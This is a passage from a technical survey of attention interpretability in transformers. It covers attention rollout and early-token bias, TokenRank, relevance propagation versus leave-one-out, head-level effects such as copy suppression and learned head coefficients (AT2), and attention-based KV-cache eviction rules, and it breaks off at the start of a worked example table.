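The ratio seems to conflict with Brunner and colleagues' finding that a position's own token supplies less than a third of its vector after a single layer. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two measures combine the tokens' contributions. Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors from other positions and then take the length of the sum, so vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. Brunner and colleagues measure the size of each token's influence separately and add the sizes. Ten vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions count as 10 by the second method but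 only about 3.2 by the first. Brunner and colleagues also included the feed-forward networks. How much of the word is left therefore depends on the measure, but by either one, a half share for every layer is only a convenience.

### Early tokens under causal masking

Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask. They warned that with a causal mask, both methods would favour early tokens, and that users should correct for the number of positions each query can attend to. The bias appears even when attention is uniform. Suppose each position in a three-token text spreads its weight evenly over itself and the tokens before it. Without a residual stream, the last position draws a third from each token after one layer. The shares for the first, second and third tokens are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 after two layers, and 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04 after three. The first token's share grows with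 each layer because every position contains some of the first token, but only the last position contains any of the last token.

For long texts, *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a formula for this case. If $x$ is a token's place in the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the density of rollout weight at $x$ after $H$ layers is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!} \left( \ln \frac{1}{x} \right)^{H-1}$$

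The first tenth of the text gets 10% of the weight after one layer, 33% after two and 97% after six.

The result does not require attention to be spread evenly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that under causal masking the product of the attention matrices converges on the first token as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. They assumed that the model's matrices stay within certain bounds and left out the residual stream. The proof relies on the softmax never giving a visible position a weight of exactly zero, so every layer shifts some weight towards the start. Letting each position attend only to a few recent ones slows the convergence but does not stop it.

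Attention sinks add to the problem, because rollout treats weight on a sink as information from it. Llama-3.1-8B puts an average weight of 0.71 on the first token. If all 32 layers matched that average, rollout with a half share for attention would move 35.5% of the remaining weight to the first token at each layer, leaving all the other tokens together with less than a millionth of the total.

Real models don't depend on their first token to that extent. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured the influence of each position on the next-token prediction in ten language models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They used gradients, averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. The profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at the start and end than in the middle. They then compared rollout with these profiles for different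 values of $\lambda$, including one measured separately in each layer. If $x$ is the residual stream before attention and $a$ is what attention adds, the measured share is

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert x + a \rVert + \lVert a \rVert - \lVert x \rVert}{2 \, \lVert x + a \rVert}$$

For instance, if $x$ and $a$ point the same way and have lengths 4 and 1, $\lambda$ is 0.2. The error in the table is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

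| Attention's share in each layer | Error against gradients (30 combinations of model and dataset) | Error against blank-out (10 models) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, no residual stream | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| One half | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Measured | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In these models, the half share is almost as bad as ignoring the residual stream. Herasimchyk and colleagues also proved, under bounds similar to those of Wu and colleagues, that any fixed positive share for attention leads to collapse onto the first token if the model is deep enough. To avoid collapse, attention's shares must shrink quickly enough with depth for their sum to stay finite.

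The good match with measured shares applies to positions and is little evidence about words. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged everything over many texts before comparing. For five of the ten models, they also left out the queries and keys and kept only the causal mask and the model's built-in preference for nearby positions. Those five calculations never used the text, so they can't show which of its words mattered, yet their errors on the main dataset were only 0.02 to 0.15.

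*RIFT* (2026) tests individual tokens instead. It argues that rollout and flow favour early tokens in language models because they add up all routes, and it scores each token by its single path of least resistance through the attention graph. On 576 prompts from four models, this score agreed better with the tokens' causal influence than rollout, flow or distance between tokens did, with an advantage of 0.23 to 0.88 in average rank correlation. Attention graphs may therefore contain more usable information than rollout extracts.

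### Attention as a Markov chain

The weights in each row of an attention matrix sum to 1, so we can read them as the probabilities that a walker standing on one token moves to another. This walk is a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel et al., 2025) points out that rollout is then a walk that uses a different matrix at each step, one for each layer.

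They propose staying with a single matrix and letting the walk go on indefinitely. The long-run share of time spent on each token, which they call TokenRank, is the vector $v$ that satisfies $v = vA$. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in the same way, so that a link from an important page counts for more. TokenRank doesn't depend on the half share, because mixing in the identity matrix leaves it unchanged:

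$$v \left( \tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 I \right) = \tfrac12 v + \tfrac12 v = v$$

The walker just stays put half the time and takes longer to settle.

Erel and colleagues tested TokenRank on image models, where the tokens are patches of a picture. They removed patches from the attention matrices in order of importance and measured how fast classification accuracy fell. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, averaged within each family of models. A lower area means a better ranking, because removing the patches that matter most makes accuracy fall early.

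| Order of removal | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Total attention received | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

TokenRank did best in every family, but adding up the attention each patch receives was nearly as good in most. The test also removes patches by setting attention weights to zero, which favors a ranking built from those weights more than changing the picture would. A transformer never applies one layer's attention repeatedly, so the long-run shares describe the matrix rather than anything the model computes.

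Plain TokenRank is useless under a causal mask because the first token can attend only to itself. A walker that reaches it never leaves, so it gets a score of 1 and every other token gets 0. PageRank avoids such traps by having the walker occasionally jump elsewhere. In *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, Kim and Park (2026) do this for language models, with jumps that favour recent tokens, and multiply the result by the length of each value vector. They use the scores to decide which cache entries to keep, so they are trying to predict which tokens will be used later, not which ones affect the answer. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the walk predicted which tokens would later receive attention better than the direct weights did. The benefit for whole models was less consistent. With 90% of the cache removed, their best version averaged 36.9 on a set of long-text tasks with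 Llama-3.1-8B, against 35.8 for the best competing method, but on Gemma-3-12B a rule that used only direct attention beat both of their versions.

### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out effects

In their original forms, rollout, flow and TokenRank leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation includes both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, names it and rollout as the two standard methods for transformers. Relevance propagation starts with the model's output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions. If a number in the network is the sum of 3 and 1 and has a relevance of 8, its two inputs get 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the input tokens add up to the output score.

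Attention is hard to handle because it multiplies the weights by the values, and both depend on the input, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them. One version of the method, AttnLRP, gives half to each, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. An older version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all the credit to the values.

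*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal splitting can give different answers for the same function. Take $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If a network computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the 4 gets 12 and the other two numbers get 6 each. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives 24 to all three either way, since setting any one to zero makes the product zero. The paper also reports the problem in trained networks. For two image classifiers that computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order, AttnLRP's results had a correlation of only 0.79.

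The softmax is a second source of error. AttnLRP approximates it by its slope at the current scores, which can poorly predict the effect of removing a token entirely. To see how much this matters, You et al. compared the two versions on BERT, trained to classify film-review sentences and full IMDB reviews. They compared each version with leave-one-out effects. They also removed tokens cumulatively, starting with either the least or the most important, and measured the gap between the two results. A larger gap means a better ranking of the tokens.

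| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, sentences | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal gap, sentences | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On sentences, treating the attention weights as fixed more than doubled the correlation, with most of the improvement coming from the middle and later layers. You et al. take this as evidence against the softmax rule. The result shows only that AttnLRP estimates a token's influence on the weights so badly that leaving it out works better; the influence itself may still matter.

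On full reviews, neither version of relevance propagation came close to leave-one-out, but the last column suggests that leave-one-out is part of the problem. Its ranking produced less than half the removal gap of either version. Hiding one word of a long review may change little, as with the review that calls a film "dull" twice, and leave-one-out then ranks the words by small and unreliable differences. A low correlation with it is therefore weak evidence against a method on such texts. Rollout still did poorly, with a much smaller removal gap than both versions on both datasets. But the formula that You and colleagues give for rollout has no residual term, so Abnar and Zuidema's version might have done somewhat better.

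## Combining heads that do different things

Attention rollout begins by averaging the weights of all the heads in a layer, and many heat maps average them over every layer as well. An average counts a weight of 0.5 the same in every head, even though some heads have almost no effect on the answer and others lower the score of the word they attend to.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head's attention weights show where it reads. Its value and output matrices determine what it writes, and we can measure what it writes against a particular answer. The model computes the score of each possible next token $t$ as the dot product of the final vector at the last position with a learned vector $u_t$. If we treat the final normalisation as a constant scaling factor, position $j$ has a direct effect on that score through head $h$ of

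$$e_j^{(h)} = \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} \, \big(\tilde v_j^{(h)} \cdot u_t\big)$$

where $i$ is the last position. The factor in brackets is the number of points that a full unit of weight would add to the score. It can be large, close to zero or negative. Contribution weights contain a similar factor, but they compare the projected value vector with the layer's output instead of with a particular answer.

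Suppose two heads divide their attention between tokens A and B. For simplicity, assume that within each head, a unit of weight has the same effect whether it is on A or B.

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Effect per unit | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Head 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −2 | −0.60 | −1.40 |
| Average weight, total effect | 0.6 | 0.4 | | −0.51 | −1.39 |

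The average weight ranks A first, by 0.6 to 0.4, and so does each token's largest weight in any head, by 0.9 to 0.7. But B lowers the answer's score by 1.39, while A lowers it by only 0.51. Neither summary shows that the tokens lower the score. A ranks first because of head 1, even though head 1's total effect on the score is only 0.1.

These effects are contributions, the amounts that each token adds to the score. Deleting a token can change the score by a different amount, as in the soup example, because its weight moves to the other token. Here, deleting either token would leave the score unchanged, since each head adds the same amount per unit of weight for both.

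### Removing heads

Models depend on some heads much more than others. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the output of one head at a time to zero in a trained English-to-French translation model. They measured the effect in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely translations match human ones. Of the 96 heads in the encoder, the part that processes the English sentence, only 8 changed the score significantly when removed, and removing 4 of those raised it. The starting score was 36.05, and the changes ranged from −0.53 to +0.24.

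In most layers, 15 of the 16 heads could be removed with little damage. The clearest exception was the last layer of attention from the French text to the English sentence, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.56 points. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from across a whole model, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads without noticeable harm, and about 40% of the heads in a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply, so many heads that can be removed individually cannot all be removed together.

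Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed an even larger share of the heads. They put a gate on each of the 48 encoder heads of an English-to-Russian model and continued training it with a penalty for every open gate. Closing 38 of the gates lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU points. On film subtitles, which are easier to translate, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points. The experiment shows how few heads the task needs, but the encoder kept training as the gates closed, so the remaining heads may have taken over useful work that the others did in the original model.

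The heads that survived longest mostly attended to the neighbouring word or to a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb's object. Voita and colleagues also used relevance propagation to estimate each head's importance and compared this with how sharply the head focused on a single token. The more important heads were usually more sharply focused, except for a first-layer head that attended to the rarest words in the sentence. It was by far the most important head in its layer, although its largest weights were low on average. A head can therefore be important even if its heat-map looks diffuse. Voita and colleagues criticised earlier work for averaging weights over heads or taking the maximum, since neither accounts for how much each head matters.

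Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, studied more recent language models, four versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They put an adjustable gate on each head and tuned only the gates to make the model better at predicting the correct text. They then continued the tuning, once with slight pressure to open the gates and once with slight pressure to close them. They called a head facilitating if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, interfering if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open, and irrelevant to the task if its gate followed the pressure.

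On grammar questions, 63% of the heads were irrelevant and 26% were facilitating, and the figures for commonsense questions were almost the same. On mathematics problems, 39% were irrelevant and 53% were facilitating. A head's importance depends on the task, which is one reason not to expect a single ranking of heads to work for every task.

It also depends on which other heads are active. Nam and colleagues repeated the tuning from ten random starting points. On grammar questions, between 68% and 73% of each model's heads were facilitating in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% in all ten. The models evidently contain many overlapping sets of heads that can do the same job. This redundancy may also matter for cache eviction, since a fact that one head has lost may still be available to another.

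Idle heads also add noise to the average. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) shows this in a simplified model of attention, where heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to put their weight on irrelevant ones. In large language models, sinks absorb much of this spare weight, but any that falls on ordinary words looks meaningful in the averaged heat-map.

### A head that suppresses the word it attends to

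A well-studied head near the top of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has a negative effect like that of Head 2 in the example above. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined it in *Copy Suppression*. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" because it is already in the text. The head detects this prediction, attends to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for the right word, "war".

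This behaviour follows from the head's matrices. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. In 85% of cases, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell the most. On real text, when the head gave a token a large weight, the same was true 78% of the time.

They then tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the score of an attended token, and only for the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly at that moment. They replaced everything else with its average value. This changed the model's predictions only 23% as much as replacing the head's whole direct output, so copy suppression accounts for about 77% of what the head does.

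A heat map of this head would highlight "love", which does matter to the prediction, but the head lowers the word's score. Suppose another head copies "love" from the text and raises its score. Averaging the heads would add their weights on "love", although their effects on its score partly cancel.

The effect per unit of weight also depends on which answer we are asking about. Attention to "love" makes "war" more likely, but it would make the prediction worse if the next word were "love". So we can't just label the head harmful and give its weights a minus sign.

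Copy suppression also complicates experiments that remove heads. In one test, John and Mary go to a shop, Mary gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to name the recipient. Three heads in GPT-2 Small are mainly responsible for copying "John" into the answer. When McDougall and colleagues removed those three, later heads partly made up for the loss. Two suppressing heads provided 39% of this compensation, because they no longer had a strong prediction of "John" to suppress. Other heads began to copy the name.

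A small change in performance can therefore mean that a head does little, or that other heads compensate when it is removed. The 2019 experiments could not distinguish between these cases. They are good evidence that the models could work without most heads when these were removed one at a time, but weaker evidence about what each head contributes when all the heads are present.

### One head with several behaviours

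A single head can also do unrelated jobs in different texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that researchers at the AI company Anthropic built for browsing a head's behaviour over a large and varied collection of text. They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, to look again at an early-layer head that earlier work had linked to counting the characters in a line. From each line break, this head attends to the previous one, which helps the model work out how long the line is.

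The same head also attends from the second token to the first in years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". In long words, it attends from later parts to earlier ones, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the behaviours are fairly likely to be distinct. Luger and colleagues note that a better test would be to split the head into three and check that the parts together reproduce the original.

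Even a clear pattern in the weights can leave out part of the rule a head follows. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns they had looked at before did not suggest a cut-off.

Another head, in the middle layers, tends to attend to things that don't belong. It was tested on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in the same country, when one was actually somewhere else. In 98% of the sentences, the head gave more weight from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. Someone reading the heat-map as a list of supporting evidence would think the foreign city supported the sentence's claim more than the other cities did, when it actually contradicts the claim.

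In one real text about a trip to Zambia, this head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", so that the country no longer stood out, the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. When they replaced it with the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The head was responding to the information about Zambia stored at "a" rather than to the word itself.

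### Features spread over several heads

Several heads can also share one job. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for this using features, which are directions in a model's vectors that often represent something recognisable, such as a name or a sentiment. They trained a substitute for one attention layer of an 18-layer model. The substitute had 100,000 features, and each could move between positions using its own mixture of the original heads' attention weights.

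Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce the layer equally well. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. A separate experiment on two layers found that some features are better described across both layers than within each one. Jermyn and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the one-head version could fit worse partly because of difficulties in training it. Still, the results suggest that the best weights to look at may be a mixture of heads that differs from one feature to the next, rather than a single head or the average.

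Attention weights also leave open why a head attended where it did. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Saying that the model attended to "Sally" does not explain much, since it could have attended to any other word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, approach the question through the attention score, which is a product of the vectors at two positions. If $f_a$ are the features at the query's position and $g_b$ those at the key's position, each scaled by how active it is, then

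$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt d} \sum_{a,b} (f_a W_Q) \cdot (g_b W_K)$$

and the largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention. At "Sally", the important key features included one for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that feature from the keys of selected heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and began to predict generic names for aunts.

They also calculate how much each head contributes to a link between a source feature and a target feature in the next layer. If the features have strengths $a_s$ and $a_t$ and directions $d_s$ and $d_t$, head $h$ contributes

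$$a_s \, a_t \, \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} \, \big(d_s W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)} \cdot d_t\big)$$

The attention weight is only one factor here, as in the formula for the answer's score. The product in brackets measures how strongly the head converts the source feature into the target feature, and it can be negative. Two heads with the same weight on "Sally" may therefore differ greatly in how much they help predict the name.

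The method explains scores better than weights, because a position's weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. It also doesn't isolate one responsible head. To change the prediction in the "Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they kept the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves.

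### Learning a coefficient for each head

An average may be a poor summary even if the separate weights contain most of the information we need. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested this by learning how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, divides the input into sources, which can be tokens, sentences or longer passages, and gives source $j$ the score

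$$\tau_j = \sum_h \theta_h \, \bar\alpha_j^{(h)}$$

Here $\bar\alpha_j^{(h)}$ is the total weight that head $h$ gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the model's response. The sum covers all heads in all layers. Setting all the coefficients $\theta_h$ to the same value gives the ordinary average. Coefficients can also be negative. In the earlier example, coefficients of 0.1 for Head 1 and −2 for Head 2 would reproduce the contributions of −0.51 and −1.39 exactly.

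To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took a response that the model had already written and randomly hid sources in the input, half of them on average, from every head in every layer. They recorded how likely the model still was to write the same response. AT2 predicts this likelihood by adding up the scores of the remaining sources. Training starts with equal coefficients and adjusts them until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measurements. Training used 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals each.

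The researchers mainly compared AT2 with a method that fits a separate score to every source in each new example, using 32 to 256 removals per example. This takes a lot of computation, but it measures the effects that AT2 is meant to predict. They also compared AT2 with average attention and the size of the gradient. On 400 test examples from each dataset, they measured how much less likely the response became after they hid the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for random removals.

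AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients, and it did about as well as the compute-intensive removal method did with a substantial number of removals. This held for summaries and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and for tracing a reasoning model's final response back to its earlier reasoning. Average attention did very badly on Phi-3.5-mini, so AT2's result there shows most clearly that the weights contained the right information but averaging hid it.

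In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game, and its response listed the distances of all three of his kicks. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while one in layer 6 and another in layer 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words. The average across heads gave its highest score to an apparently arbitrary token, but AT2 gave high scores to words related to the response.

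Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions also worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients learned from single tokens worked for whole sentences. So a head may be a fairly steady guide to which parts of the input matter even if it does different things in different texts.

Once trained, AT2 attributes an example in less than half the time of running the model once, even if it has to recompute the attention weights because FlashAttention doesn't save them. The more compute-intensive method needs at least 32 runs per example for similar results. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs, so it uses less compute overall after roughly 2,000 examples.

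Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve answers. In a dataset where each question depends on two passages among many distracting ones, they kept only the passages that AT2 ranked highest and asked the model again. The answers improved more than when they ranked passages by average attention or by 32 removals per question.

### What the coefficients add

AT2 is good evidence that attention weights contain information about how much tokens affect the answer. But the weights don't show how much each head's attention should count or in which direction, which AT2 gets from removal experiments. There is no obvious substitute for these experiments. A rule such as "use the middle layers" would not carry over from one model to another, because the largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across the layers of the other two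 models.

A large coefficient also does not show that a head has much effect on the answer. Training raises the coefficients of heads that attend to influential sources, whether or not those heads pass on the sources' content. A head that happens to attend to the same words as the important heads could therefore get a large coefficient even if its output is close to zero.

AT2 also assumes that the effects of different sources add up, so it can't represent redundancy, as in the review that calls a film "dull" twice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that attention helps to form the whole range of possible next tokens. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to words that support both, and the weights don't show which words support the one it wrote. A single coefficient has the same difficulty with copy suppression, where the effect of attention depends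 on whether the attended word is the answer.

AT2's advantage over the average was also less consistent on a different task. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, used both methods to find the sources of statements in long conversations in which an assistant looks things up with software tools and refers back to earlier turns. The table shows the percentage of original sources, such as a user's message, that each method found. "One pass" means scoring the whole conversation at once. "Traced back" means finding the turns that a statement drew on, then the turns those drew on, and so on.

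| Model and dataset | Average, one pass | AT2, one pass | Average, traced back | AT2, traced back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConFETTI | 34.6 | 38.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TauBench | 18.6 | 21.0 | 89.1 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ConFETTI | 34.6 | 44.8 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TauBench | 16.0 | 23.3 | 88.5 | 89.3 |

In one pass, AT2 found 2 to 10 percentage points more of the sources. On a stricter measure that also checks the links between turns, it scored up to 1.2 points higher on ConFETTI but 1.5 to 3.3 points lower on TauBench. Tracing back made far more difference than the choice of coefficients. Once the assistant has repeated a customer's booking number, later text can draw on the repetition, so the weights no longer lead directly to the customer's message. This resembles the mixing of tokens between layers, but here the information moves through text the model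 has written.

These results don't contradict AT2's success in predicting the effects of removals, because Tang and colleagues measured agreement with reference answers. Other language models had produced those answers, with some human checking, by working out where each statement came from. On TauBench, a different model had also written the conversations, so the attention weights came from a model that only read them.

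The distinction matters even more for a newer method that also learns coefficients from removals. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models that choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. They removed one passage at a time from 44,747 training questions, recorded the change in the probability of the chosen answer, and fitted coefficients to predict it. Besides the attention from the last position, they used the average attention from a few positions just before it. Adding this average brought the largest improvement over AT2. The method adds only 2% to 7% to the time the model takes to answer.

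They tested the new method on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the relevant evidence. On 20 of 24 models, its top-ranked passage matched the marked evidence more often than the top passage from leave-one-out did, although it had learned only from leave-one-out effects. The two methods were roughly equal when a single passage strongly affected the prediction. The new method did better when several passages contained the same evidence, a known weakness of leave-one-out.

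But it also did better on questions that the model answered without relying on the text. For those questions, the marked passage is relevant but had little influence on the model, so a faithful explanation should not rank it highly. Cheng and colleagues say that they want evidence relevant to the question, not necessarily whatever influenced the prediction.

In one of their robustness tests, the model judged whether proposed answers to 550 questions about company accounts were correct. The proposed answer was the true figure, a wrong figure or just the letter "x". Changing it barely affected how often the new method found the marked evidence, while leave-one-out's success rate fell by 60% or more in some cases. The steadier method is clearly more useful to someone who wants to check the accounts. But a model can reject "x" without looking at the accounts, so leave-one-out may have correctly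 shown that the marked passage no longer mattered to the model's decision.

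## Using past attention to choose which cache entries to keep

Choosing which cache entries to keep requires less information from attention weights than explaining an answer does. An eviction rule only has to rank the entries within one key-value head of one layer. It deletes the key and value at a position whatever they contain, so it doesn't matter which input words their information came from. The rule also doesn't have to combine weights from heads that do different jobs, except for the few query heads that share a key-value head.

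There is also a mathematical reason to trust small weights. Suppose a head deletes a set of entries that together have a share $p$ of the weight for some query. Shi and Gu (2026), in *Trust the Mass*, show that the head's output for that query shifts by exactly

$$p \, \lVert m_{\text{deleted}} - m_{\text{kept}} \rVert$$

where $m_{\text{deleted}}$ and $m_{\text{kept}}$ are the weighted averages of the values in the two groups. If the deleted entries have 1% of the weight, the output shifts by 1% of the distance between these averages. A small total weight therefore limits the damage.

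Shi and Gu found that for a known query, keeping the entries with the largest weights comes close to the best possible choice. But $p$ depends on the query, and later queries don't exist yet, so an eviction rule has to predict which entries they will give weight to.

### Four rules from 2023 and 2024

Liu, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Scissorhands*, suggested that importance persists: a token that matters to later queries will almost always have mattered to earlier ones. To test this, they split texts in half and looked at the tokens in the first half. They counted a token as important to the query at position $t$ if its weight was above $1/t$, which is what every token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. Let $A$ be the set of first-half tokens that were important to at least one query in the first half, and $B$ the set that were important to at least one query in the second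 half. Then

$$\text{persistence ratio} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

In Meta's OPT language models, the ratio was above 95% in most layers and lower in the last ones. $A$ was considerably smaller than the first half, so the ratio wasn't high merely because nearly every token had counted as important at some point.

This is good evidence for ordinary running text, but a ratio of 95% still allows serious errors. If later queries use 100 tokens, five of them never mattered before, and those five may be the telephone number that somebody asks for. $A$ also includes every token that ever received an above-average weight, and a small cache can't hold all of them.

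When a head's cache exceeds its budget, the Scissorhands rule counts how often each entry's weight was below $1/t$ over a fixed number of recent steps, then deletes the entries with the highest counts. It always keeps the newest tokens. Liu and colleagues report that this made the cache up to five times smaller without making the models worse.

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *H₂O*, add up the weights instead of counting the low ones. Each entry has a running total of all the weight it has received so far:

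$$H_j(t) = \sum_{i=j}^{t} \alpha_{ij}$$

At every step, the head adds the newest query's weights to the totals. Once the cache is full, the head deletes the entry with the lowest total. It reserves half of the available space for the most recent tokens, which haven't had time to build up a total. The table shows accuracy on four sets of short questions when OPT-30B could keep 20% of its cache.

| Cache | COPA | OpenBookQA | PIQA | WinoGrande |
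|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.00 | 43.20 | 78.51 | 70.24 |
| Recent tokens only | 48.00 | 25.20 | 55.82 | 49.17 |
| Recent tokens and highest totals | 84.00 | 43.00 | 78.45 | 69.06 |

The model did little better than guessing when the cache kept only recent tokens, but almost as well as with the full cache when it also kept the tokens with the highest total attention weight. Some of that improvement may come from keeping the attention sink at the start of the text, which a cache of recent tokens lacks, so the result is not clear evidence that accumulated weight finds the tokens with useful content.

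Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, measured how much losing the sink raises perplexity. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the 1,024 most recent tokens in the cache, its perplexity was 5,158. With the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones, it was 5.40. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60, which confirms that the content of a sink hardly matters. Losing the first tokens raised perplexity less in other models. Falcon-7B's perplexity, for instance, was 17.9 without them and 12.1 with them.

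Xiao and colleagues proposed StreamingLLM, a rule that always keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones. It relies on the general finding that heads attend to the start of the text, rather than measuring attention weights while the model runs. Models could continue a text for 4 million tokens this way, but they lost everything between the first tokens and the recent window. Xiao and colleagues say the rule does not extend the amount of text a model can use.

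H₂O normally keeps the sink without a special rule, because the sink accumulates by far the most attention. Much of H₂O's advantage over a cache of recent tokens may therefore come from keeping one or a few tokens with almost no content. Some of the advantage probably has another source, since Zhang and colleagues later measured lower perplexity with H₂O than with StreamingLLM on very long texts.

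Answering the questions in the table also required little of the text that H₂O deleted. Each prompt contained five worked examples before the real question, but in a related comparison, a model with a full cache and no examples scored only 1.2 to 5 points lower on the same four tasks.

Running totals also favour early tokens, because causal masking lets more queries attend to them. An entry that received a weight of 0.001 from each of 1,000 queries has a total of 1. An entry that received 0.05 from each of the last ten queries has a total of 0.5, although it is probably more useful now.

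Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SnapKV*, avoid this by using only the last queries in the prompt, which they call the observation window. If the prompt has $n$ tokens and the window has $L$, each earlier entry gets the sum

$$C_j = \sum_{i=n-L+1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}$$

A pooling step then combines each sum with its neighbours', for example by replacing it with the largest sum within a few positions. Each head keeps the entries with the highest pooled sums, along with the whole window, and deletes the rest before the model starts generating text. Without pooling, a head might keep the country code of a telephone number and delete the other digits, and the model would then generate made-up digits in their place.

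Li and colleagues chose the end of the prompt after comparing 20 windows of 128 tokens in long conversations. The entries selected using attention from the last window were nearly the same as those the model used when it wrote its reply, and the overlap stayed high over the next 512 tokens. In one test, a model that kept only 1,024 prompt entries per head had to find a sentence hidden in a document of up to 380,000 tokens. It found the sentence in documents of up to 140,000 tokens and was only slightly less accurate on longer ones.

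In some models, a single query is much less reliable than a window of queries for choosing which entries to keep. Shi and Gu hid a passkey in a text and let Llama-3.2-1B keep 128 cache entries per head. The model recovered the passkey 99% of the time when it chose entries using a running window of queries, but only 10% of the time when it used the latest query alone. In three Qwen3 models, the gap between the two methods was much smaller at the budgets tested, 32 and 64 entries per head.

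The following made-up example applies three of the rules to one head after eight tokens. The budget is four entries, and SnapKV uses a window of two queries without pooling.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
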